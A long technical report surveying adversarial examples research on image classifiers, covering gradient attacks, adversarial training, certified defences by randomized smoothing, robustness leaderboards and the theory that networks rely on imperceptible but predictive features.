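# What Adversarial Examples Research Contributed Beyond Robustness

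## Adversarial examples and what the research set out to do

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong while a person would still judge it correctly. In the standard case, a neural network labels a photograph correctly, an attacker changes many of its pixels by amounts too small to notice, and the network then mislabels the altered copy, often with high confidence. Attackers can do the same with sound recordings and computer files.

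Researchers first described the effect in deep neural networks in 2013, and over the following decade they wrote thousands of papers about it, many proposing a defence or breaking one. The main aim was to build a classifier that stays accurate when an attacker makes small changes to its input. Nobody has yet built an image classifier that resists such changes as well as people do. But the attempt changed how researchers study what networks learn, how they compare machine vision with human vision, how they test defences, and what they accept as evidence.

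### Two discoveries in 2013

A neural network classifier turns the numbers in its input into a score for each possible label, using a large set of adjustable weights. Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the weights until the errors fall. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, did the reverse: they held the weights of a trained network fixed and adjusted the image. For an image $x$ made of $m$ pixel values between 0 and 1, they looked for the smallest change $r$ that would make the classifier $f$ output a label $l$ of their choice:

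$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

Here $\|r\|_2$ is the Euclidean length of the change. The exact problem is hard to solve, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation routine, which succeeded on every image they tried. They made AlexNet, a leading image-recognition network of the time, classify randomly chosen pictures as "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

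Random noise lowered accuracy far less than adversarial changes did, even when the noise was much larger. On MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, and a network still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

They also found that the examples transfer from one network to another. They split the MNIST training images into two halves, trained one network on each half, and made adversarial examples for the first. The smallest changes that fooled the first network every time caused an error rate of only 5.9% in the second, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When the team enlarged the changes to a standard deviation of 0.1, the second network's error rate rose to 43%, while noise of that size caused 2.7%. The weakness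 was therefore not limited to one training run, although the smallest changes transferred poorly.

Szegedy and colleagues also found that images that strongly activate a random combination of units in a network tend to resemble each other, just as images that strongly activate a single unit do. They concluded that the meaningful information lies in a layer's whole space of activations and not in its individual units, which matters for later theories of how networks store features.

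A second group came to the problem from computer security. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, attacked programs that detect malicious PDF files by counting the keywords in a file's structure. An attacker can add keywords but cannot easily remove them without breaking the file. Adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear detector. The method altered the file by following the gradient, the direction in which the detector's score changes fastest. If the altered file went beyond a maximum distance from the original, the method moved it back to that limit. The group used the same method to make a digit classifier classify a 3 as a 7.

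Neural networks at first looked much harder to evade than the linear detectors. Biggio and colleagues traced this to regions where the gradient of the network's score was close to zero, which stalled the attack. The attack could progress again once they added a term that moved the file's statistics towards those of legitimate files. The networks had looked resistant largely because of a weakness in the attack, and for years afterwards researchers evaluating defences made the same mistake of treating a failed attack as evidence of robustness.

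The idea predates both 2013 papers. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) date the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get a spam email past a linear filter and leave it readable. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) treats the two papers from 2013 as concurrent work and recalls coining the term "adversarial examples" while helping to write the Szegedy paper. Security researchers already called these evasion attacks, and NIST, the US standards agency, still uses that name in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

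### The terms of the game

The change added to an input is the perturbation, usually written $\delta$. Researchers need a rule for how large it may be, and two rules dominate:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} \le \varepsilon$$

The $\ell_\infty$ bound on the left lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to $\varepsilon$. The $\ell_2$ bound limits the Euclidean length of the change, so the attacker may change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. The usual test bed is CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. Each pixel has three colour values, so each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust and ordinary classifiers, uses the standard settings of $\varepsilon = 8/255$ under $\ell_\infty$ or 0.5 under $\ell_2$ for CIFAR-10,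 and 4/255 under $\ell_\infty$ for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

A bound on the perturbation is one part of a threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that even researchers with no interest in security need a threat model, because without one no experiment could contradict the claim that a model is robust. An attacker with white-box access knows everything about the model, including its weights, while one with black-box access can at most send inputs and see the outputs.

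Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. For $n$ test images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, the ideal version of robust accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\, i : f(x_i+\delta)=y_i \ \text{for every allowed } \delta \,\}$$

Checking every allowed perturbation usually takes too much computation, so researchers run a particular attack and report the share of inputs that the model still gets right. This share is an upper bound on the one a full check would give, since a better attack may find errors that the first attack missed.

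### Why small changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples were rare "pockets" spread densely through the space of images, much as the rational numbers are spread among the reals. Almost every test image would then have one nearby, but random sampling would hardly ever find it. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered a simpler explanation, that adversarial examples are caused by linear behaviour in a space with very many dimensions.

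Take a classifier that multiplies each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by a weight and adds up the results. A positive total means "cat". Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker may move each value by at most 8/255, or about 0.031. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker moves each value up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. Every one of the 3,072 small contributions then has the same sign:

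$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} w^\top \delta \;=\; \varepsilon \|w\|_1 \;=\; \frac{8}{255}\times 3072 \times 0.01 \;\approx\; 0.96$$

The $\ell_1$ norm, $\|w\|_1$, is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. If the attacker instead picks the direction of each change by tossing a coin, most contributions cancel, and the typical total is $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$, or about 0.017, some 55 times smaller. Random noise of this size would almost never flip the sign of a score of −0.5, but the chosen perturbation would.

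The factor of 55 is the square root of 3,072, so the gap widens as images get larger. This gap explains why noise is a poor test. The two bounds are also not interchangeable, because the perturbation in the example has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the standard $\ell_2$ limit for the same images.

A deep network is not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common designs are close enough to it, because engineers choose nearly linear components to make training easier. If so, an attacker can replace the network's loss $L$ (the number that training tries to make small) by its straight-line approximation around the image and use the same trick. The result is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, in which $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $y$ for the correct label:

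$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The method requires only one gradient calculation. On MNIST with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, it raised a deep network's error rate to 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers.

That success was evidence for the linear account, and so was the way adversarial examples transferred between models. When a deep network and a plain linear classifier both got an adversarial example wrong, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The deep network agreed 54.3% of the time with a much less linear network, whose units respond only to inputs near particular points. Two years later, *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called the linear explanation "currently generally accepted" but proposed a rival.

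Later measurements weakened the strict version of the linearity explanation. Many networks are made of linear pieces joined together, and the strict version assumes that an image and its FGSM counterpart lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they did not, and that the network bent more along the FGSM direction than along random ones. The arithmetic still holds for linear classifiers, but near-linearity cannot fully explain adversarial examples in deep networks. Later explanations focused instead on the features that networks learn from their data.

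### Stronger attacks and adversarial training

If a network bends, a single long step may overshoot or miss the worst point. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many short steps and recalculates the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

The attack starts from a random point near the original image $x$. At each step it moves by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The operation $\Pi$ then pulls the result back into the region allowed by $\mathcal{S}$, the set of permitted perturbations. Biggio's group had already combined a gradient step with a projection. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made PGD the standard attack and built a defence around it.

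Their defence is adversarial training, which they wrote as a minimum over weights of a maximum over perturbations:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over images and labels from the data $\mathcal{D}$. For each batch of training images, PGD searches for the perturbations that most increase the current network's loss, so the attacks change as the network trains. An ordinary training step then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed images.

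Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained on a mixture of clean and FGSM images, and on MNIST this cut the error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues found that at larger values of $\varepsilon$, their FGSM-trained networks learned to handle the narrow set of images that FGSM produces but had no resistance to PGD.

PGD could also miss the true maximum of the loss, so Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points around each of several images. The runs ended in many different places but always reached about the same loss. They therefore conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better. There could still be rare points with much higher loss that gradients do not lead to.

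Their CIFAR-10 results give a sense of where the field stood in 2017:

| Test of the adversarially trained network, $\varepsilon = 8/255$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

The same kind of network reached 95.2% on unaltered images after ordinary training, so making it resistant lowered that accuracy by about eight percentage points. The figures also show how much a robustness claim depends on the attack used to test it. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory", but accuracy on MNIST stayed above 89% under their strongest attacks, and they wrote that "secure neural networks are within reach".

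### What researchers hoped to achieve

Security became the most common reason to work on the problem. Mądry and colleagues opened their paper with self-driving cars, face recognition and malware detection, and dozens of defence papers cited similar threats. The mathematics matched these threats only loosely. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) searched for real situations in which an attacker would have to start from a given image and change it imperceptibly, and found none. For example, someone streaming a pirated boxing match can get past a copyright filter by cropping the picture or filming a television screen, because viewers will tolerate the changes. Gilmer and colleagues also showed that the accuracy of the MNIST defence from Mądry's group fell to zero when they ignored its bound and altered only the background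 around each digit.

The first papers aimed instead to make networks generalise better, meaning that they would make fewer mistakes on new, unaltered data. Szegedy and colleagues hoped that training on adversarial examples would do this, and a small MNIST network trained this way got below 1.2% test error, against 1.6% with weight decay and about 1.3% with dropout, two standard techniques. Goodfellow and colleagues likewise reduced a stronger network's error from 0.94% to 0.84%. The hope faded for image classifiers once defences grew stronger, because most of them lowered accuracy on unaltered images, as happened with the CIFAR-10 network above.

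Researchers also wanted to understand what networks learn. Goodfellow and colleagues compared a classifier to a "Potemkin village" because it works well on natural images but other inputs expose it as a façade. Carlini and colleagues treated robustness as a measure of the gap between machine and human abilities, which ordinary accuracy does not capture. They also valued attacks for finding rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker who searches for it may find it quickly.

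Small perturbations were thus a stand-in for several larger problems. Goodfellow called the bounded-perturbation game the "drosophila" of the field, after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is convenient. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) described it as a simpler proxy for worst-case behaviour in high-stakes uses. Carlini and colleagues defended the choice, arguing that a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too, although withstanding those changes does not guarantee that it will withstand realistic attackers. Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow among them, replied that the best solutions had only optimised the proxy and did not seem to work against other threats.

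Because these motives were mixed, this report takes the stated goal to be high robust accuracy under small worst-case perturbations, which is what defence papers competed to raise. A spillover is a result, method or habit from a line of research that proves useful for something other than its stated goal. The choice of goal affects the verdict, because it makes a discovery about what networks learn a spillover, even though such discoveries were part of the goal for some of the people who started the work.

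## How far the research got towards robust classifiers

The best CIFAR-10 classifiers now label about three quarters of test images correctly under the standard attack at ε = 8/255, up from under half in 2017. Most of the improvement came before 2021, and the best classifiers still mislabel many altered images that people label correctly.

### The record on CIFAR-10

The main record of progress is RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. The network from Mądry's group has a robust accuracy of 44.0% there, slightly below the 45.8% in the original paper. Later records on the leaderboard were as follows:

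| Year | Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | None | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | Real | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | Real | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2021 | Real | 92.2% | 66.6% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic | 93.7% | 73.7% |

Robust accuracy rose by about 22 percentage points in the first three years and by about 8 in the next four. Extra data explains much of the rise. The team behind the 2020 record also trained a network of the same design without extra images, and it reached only 57.1%. The synthetic images in the last two rows come from image generators, mostly diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into pictures by removing the noise.

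*VanillaBench* gives a higher figure, 75.28%, as the best result. That figure comes from MeanSparse, a method that suppresses small variations in the internal features of the 2024 record network. An attack adapted to this operation reduces its robust accuracy to 73.10%, so RobustBench ranks MeanSparse second, behind the original network. The same thing happened on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes, where RobustBench lowers the MeanSparse figure from 44.78% to 42.25%.

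One result that was not on the leaderboard in April 2026 may be a real advance. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues reported 74.97% robust accuracy and 95.76% clean accuracy with a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Earlier record holders used convolutional networks. The new result's robust accuracy was measured only with AutoAttack.

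Nothing since then has clearly beaten the record. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists the 2024 network as first on RobustBench. Training methods have continued to improve. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports gains in both clean and robust accuracy from using a diffusion model's internal representations as well as the images it generates. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026) reported 50.45% for a small network with a form of adversarial training that takes little compute. About half of the runs with this method had previously collapsed, and a safeguard prevented collapse in all four runs that used it.

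### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Defence papers report a robust model's clean accuracy but rarely say what an ordinary model would have scored. *VanillaBench* fills this gap for 186 robust models on four RobustBench leaderboards. For each one it subtracts the clean accuracy of an ordinary model, and it repeats the comparison with several choices of ordinary model. These include the best on record, the median, the best available in the year the robust model appeared, and one with the same or a similar design. The averages below are in percentage points:

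| Test | Robust models | Mean robust accuracy | Clean accuracy against best ordinary model | Clean accuracy against similar design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 98 | 53.4% | −12.0 | −7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 20 | 76.4% | −7.7 | −3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 38 | 32.1% | −29.5 | −17.5 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 30 | 46.7% | −17.9 | −8.5 |

The last column is the better estimate of how much adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy, because robust models often use designs that would not top an ordinary leaderboard anyway. The estimate is still rough, because nobody had published an ordinary score for the exact design of 94 of the 184 matched models, so the comparison uses a related design's score for those. With exact matches only, the estimated drop on CIFAR-100 shrinks from 17.5 to 14.0 points. Some of the robust models also had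 extra training data, which probably makes the drop look smaller than it is.

Robust models now lose less accuracy on unaltered images than they used to. In 2019 the average robust ImageNet model was 25 points less accurate on these images than the best ordinary model, and by 2024 the difference was just under 14 points. Robust models also gain a good deal of resistance in return for the lost accuracy. The ordinary network that RobustBench includes for comparison classifies 94.8% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, but none under attack. But accuracy under attack is still much lower on harder tasks, and the top CIFAR-100 model gets only 42.7% of images right.

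### How much more computing power could achieve

The team that holds first place on RobustBench also asked whether larger networks and more data would be enough. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss. If the synthetic images were as good as real ones, it would be

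$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants estimated from the training runs. As $N$ and $D$ grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and only $E$ remains. Bartoldson and colleagues converted this remaining loss into a robust accuracy of about 90%, which is the most that scaling could achieve if the formula holds.

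Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or by their estimate some 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end GPUs. Training their record network took a little over $10^{21}$, so the estimate assumes that the formula holds across almost nine further powers of ten. They fitted it to a single family of convolutional networks, and the transformer result suggests that other designs may do at least as well. The exact ceiling is therefore uncertain, but relying on more computation alone looks infeasible with the methods of 2024.

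The record network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team labelled the altered versions of these images and got about 64% right on average, while GPT-4, then a leading AI model, got 44%. If people also labelled correctly every image the network got right, their accuracy on the full set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling for networks.

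People mislabelled some of the images because the attack had changed what they showed. Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the images as invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of these, the network and most of the human raters chose the same wrong label. An adversarial example is usually defined as an image that a person still judges correctly, so such images don't qualify, and researchers should not aim for a perfect score at ε = 8/255.

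Removing the invalid images still leaves the network about 17 points behind people, because its score rises from 73.7% to 79.5% while the estimated human score rises from 90.5% to 96.5%. This gap is a rough estimate, since it relies on only three raters, all from the research team, and nobody checked the assumption about the other 7,371 images. The attack was also designed to fool the network. People might do worse against perturbations designed for them, but no one can calculate the gradients of a human visual system to design such perturbations the same way.

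In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (March 2026), Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli also point to a gap between the images a network classifies as, say, a cat and real photographs of cats. To map the set of images a network assigns to a class, they repeatedly started from random noise and adjusted it until the network classified it with more than 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, these images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of one class varied in about 10 by the same measure. A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to almost any image, so a tiny change to a photograph of a dog can make the network classify it as a cat.

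Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy accepted sets of images with fewer dimensions, but even the most robust networks' sets had far more dimensions than the set of real photographs. The comparison with people is less reliable than the comparison between networks, because Salvatore and colleagues used photographs to represent what people see as a cat. People also recognise a cat in a photograph with faint noise added in any direction, so the set of images they accept must have far more dimensions than the set of photographs.

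### Guarantees from random noise

A better attack could lower any of the robust accuracies given so far. A certified defence avoids this problem by proving that no perturbation up to a certain size can change the prediction. Early certification methods worked only on small networks. Randomised smoothing was the first to work on full-size ImageNet images. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the best possible general guarantee for it under the $\ell_2$ bound.

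The method turns any classifier $f$ into a new classifier $g$ that takes a vote. It makes many copies of the image $x$, adds different random noise to each, and returns the label that $f$ gives most often:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c \Pr\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big), \qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Here $\eta$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the winning label has a probability of at least $p_A$, and $p_A$ is above one half, then no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

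$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can change the vote. The function $\Phi(z)$ gives the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse.

To see why, suppose an attacker adds $\delta$ to the image. This shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$, and some of them may cross into a region where $f$ gives a different label. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would lose the most votes. Among all classifiers that give the winning label with probability $p_A$ before the shift, the worst is a linear one whose boundary lies at right angles to $\delta$. After the shift, its probability of giving that label is

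$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

This stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < R$. Every other classifier keeps at least as many votes, so the proof doesn't depend on the network's internal workings.

Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it by sampling. For each image they used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label, then 100,000 new copies to count how often that label won. The count gave them a lower limit for $p_A$ that had at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. When the limit was one half or less, the procedure gave no certificate. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and a lower limit of 97.7%, for example, $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ is about 2 and the certified radius is 0.5.

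At that radius they certified correct predictions for 49% of ImageNet test images, with a clean accuracy of 67%. Each certificate took 110 seconds to compute. The guarantee also covers only very small changes. A change of Euclidean length 0.5, spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a standard ImageNet picture, shifts each value by about a third of one brightness step, whereas the usual $\ell_\infty$ test allows four steps.

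Smoothing works only if the underlying classifier can recognise noisy images. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on such images, but Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues instead removed the noise first with an existing diffusion model in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022). They chose the stage of the diffusion process whose noise level matched $\sigma$, ran the denoiser once, and passed the result to an existing classifier. Running the denoiser through all its usual steps gave worse results, perhaps because it added details that were not in the original image.

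Without any new training, this combination certified 71.1% of a sample of 1,000 ImageNet images at radius 0.5, 14 points above the previous best. Its clean accuracy was 82.8%, compared with 88.6% for the same classifier without the noise. At a radius of 3, it did worse than earlier methods. Two years later, *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) still described randomised smoothing as one of the leading ways to obtain provable guarantees.

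These certificates are the best argument that the field partly succeeded. They do not depend on which attacks researchers have thought of, and they work on large images. But as with the CIFAR-10 records, much of the improvement came from diffusion models, which other researchers had developed to generate images.

### Carlini's two verdicts

In his 2022 slides *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Nicholas Carlini, who has broken many published defences, compared progress on robust classifiers with progress in two other fields. Image generation had improved enormously since 2014, while classifiers remained easy to fool. Cryptography researchers had taken less than six years to reach an encryption standard that he called "basically perfect", while people in his own field were still publishing defences that undergraduates could break.

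But he answered "Obviously not" to the question of whether there had been zero progress. Researchers had learned how to evaluate defences properly if they tried hard, and certified robustness on ImageNet surprised him most.

He was harsher in a later talk to AI alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. He said the field had written over nine thousand papers in ten years and had made "very limited progress" on one small problem. In 2020, he said, the trend in CIFAR-10 records had suggested that robust accuracy would be around 90% by the time of the talk, but it had levelled off. The leaderboard does show a slowdown, although accuracy still rose 8 points in four years. His two verdicts are compatible, because in the first he counted better evaluation and certificates as progress, while in the second he looked mainly at the score the field had set out to raise.

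### Whether small perturbations were the right problem

In the later talk, Carlini also suggested that the field may have chosen too hard a problem by giving the attacker full access to the model and the power to alter any pixel. Gilmer and colleagues objected instead that real attackers seldom need to keep their changes imperceptible. Carlini raised the same doubt in slides from 2022, asking "Who even is the adversary here?", and called for more work on attacks and defences for practical systems.

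The usual reply that robustness requires resistance to small perturbations holds only if the real attacker has all the powers that the test allows. Someone who holds an object up to a camera cannot set individual pixel values, and someone who sends pictures to an online service usually cannot read the model's weights. A classifier could fail the standard white-box test and still resist both attackers.

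Passing a test of adversarial robustness doesn't guarantee much about how a model handles other changes to an image. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* tested models on masks, image corruptions and changes of style, and found that adversarial fine-tuning helped one common network handle changes in structure but not changes in colour.

The reply is more convincing when the aim is reliability. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini granted that nobody will attack a system by making it mistake a cat for guacamole. He argued that such attacks still matter, because if a deliberate search cannot make a system fail, chance alone will not either. It is therefore a problem for reliability that the best networks still misclassify pictures that people can recognise, even if no criminal would ever use the perturbations. The raters in Bartoldson's study recognised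 most of the pictures that fooled the record network.

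## Predictive patterns in data that people cannot see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that adversarial examples often work by changing patterns that really do help to predict the label. Photographs contain faint patterns of this kind that people do not notice. A network trained only for accuracy uses any pattern that helps, and an attacker can reverse the faint ones with a change too small to see. Before 2019, most researchers had treated adversarial examples as a malfunction caused by too little training data or by the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions.

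### A toy model of the trade-off

The idea grew out of a small mathematical model from the same group at MIT. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) defined data with a label $y$ that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first input component, $x_1$, equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. The other $d$ components are each weakly predictive of the label and are drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1.

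Take $p = 0.95$, $d = 100$ and $\eta = 0.3$. The sign of a single weak component matches the label only about 62% of the time. But the average of all 100 has a mean of $0.3y$ and a standard deviation of only 0.1, so its sign is correct with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.3}{0.1}\right)=\Phi(3)\approx 99.9\%$$

where $\Phi$ is again the standard normal distribution function. An attacker who may move every component by 0.6 shifts each weak one against the label, and the probability becomes

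$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.3-0.6}{0.1}\right)=\Phi(-3)\approx 0.1\%$$

A classifier that uses only $x_1$ is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, because a shift of 0.6 cannot change the sign of a value of +1 or −1. With more weak components, the attack can be much smaller. With 10,000, a mean of 0.03 gives the same 99.9% accuracy, and a shift of 0.06 reduces it to about 0.1%.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can avoid this trade-off. If its clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, its robust accuracy against shifts of $2\eta$ is at most

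$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

which is $19\delta$ when $p = 0.95$. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore cannot exceed 19% under attack. The reason is that the attack makes the weak components look exactly as they would for the opposite label. In natural data, $x_1$ points against the label in 5% of cases, and the weak components are then the better guide. Under attack, $x_1$ and the weak components conflict in 95% of cases, and $x_1$ is the better guide. The classifier cannot tell the two situations apart, so whatever it gains on natural data by trusting the weak components costs it up to 19 times as much under attack.

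More data does not help, because the trade-off is a property of the distribution. This may explain why adversarial training only partly fulfilled the early hope that it would improve ordinary accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues found that it improved accuracy when they trained on few images, especially on MNIST, but lowered it when they used the full datasets.

It is unclear whether real photographs resemble the model. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that the model's attack does not produce proper adversarial examples. An adversarial example should keep its true label, and an input whose weak components have all been shifted to favor the other class may really belong to that class. The model describes vision only if people judge by something like $x_1$ and ignore the weak components. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) finds that pictures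 from different classes almost never lie close together in standard image datasets. A classifier that is both accurate and robust should therefore exist, and the trade-off is "not intrinsic" to image classification.

Tsipras and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They wrote that even if such a classifier exists, some of the accuracy of current networks may come from brittle patterns and would be lost if training removed those patterns. This weaker claim fits the evidence better. The loss of clean accuracy has shrunk since 2019 but not vanished, so at least part of it came from the methods and data of the time.

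### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues generalised the distinction between $x_1$ and the weak components. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With labels of +1 and −1, a feature is $\rho$-useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,y\cdot f(x)\,\big]\ \ge\ \rho \qquad (\rho>0)$$

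It is $\gamma$-robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ \ge\ \gamma \qquad (\gamma>0)$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of allowed perturbations, and $\inf$ means the lowest value the attacker can reach. A useful, non-robust feature satisfies the first condition but fails the second even at $\gamma = 0$.

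In the toy model, the attack reduces the usefulness of $x_1$ from 0.9 to 0.3, which is still positive, so $x_1$ is robust. The scaled average of the weak components has a usefulness of about 0.95, but the attack turns this into −0.95. Ordinary training favours the average because it rewards only usefulness, while adversarial training penalises the average because a feature that an attacker can reverse raises the loss.

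### Removing the brittle patterns from a dataset

If brittle patterns in the data make networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, ordinary training on data without those patterns should produce a more robust network. Nobody can list the features in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to filter out the brittle ones. They treated the activations of its second-to-last layer, written $g(x)$, as the features that this network uses.

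For each CIFAR-10 training image $x$, they started from a different training image, chosen at random, and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps to solve

$$\min_{x_r}\ \|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2$$

The result $x_r$ produces nearly the same activations as $x$, and they gave it the label of $x$. Anything left over from the starting image is unrelated to that label, because they picked the starting image without regard to class. They then trained a new network normally on these images and tested it on the original test set. As a control, they built a second dataset by the same procedure, but matched the activations of an ordinary network.

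| Training of the network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, $\ell_2$ 0.25 | Robust accuracy, $\ell_2$ 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, images filtered by the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images filtered by an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The filtered data gave the new network considerable resistance to attacks, although it saw none in training. The new network was still far less robust than the one used as the filter, and this gap became important in later tests.

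### Learning from labels that look wrong

The other experiment is stranger and has held up better. Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class for each training image and used PGD to find a perturbation, with a Euclidean length of at most 0.5, that made an ordinary network assign the image to that class. They then changed the image's label to the target class. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat", which would look like a labelling error to a person. They trained a new network on only these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

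In one dataset they chose the target class at random. In another they always used the next class on the list, so every cat was labeled "deer" and every dog "frog". They repeated both on a simplified version of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
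| Perturbed images, next-class labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. Anything the new network had learned about real cats came from perturbations that people can hardly see, added to pictures of other things.

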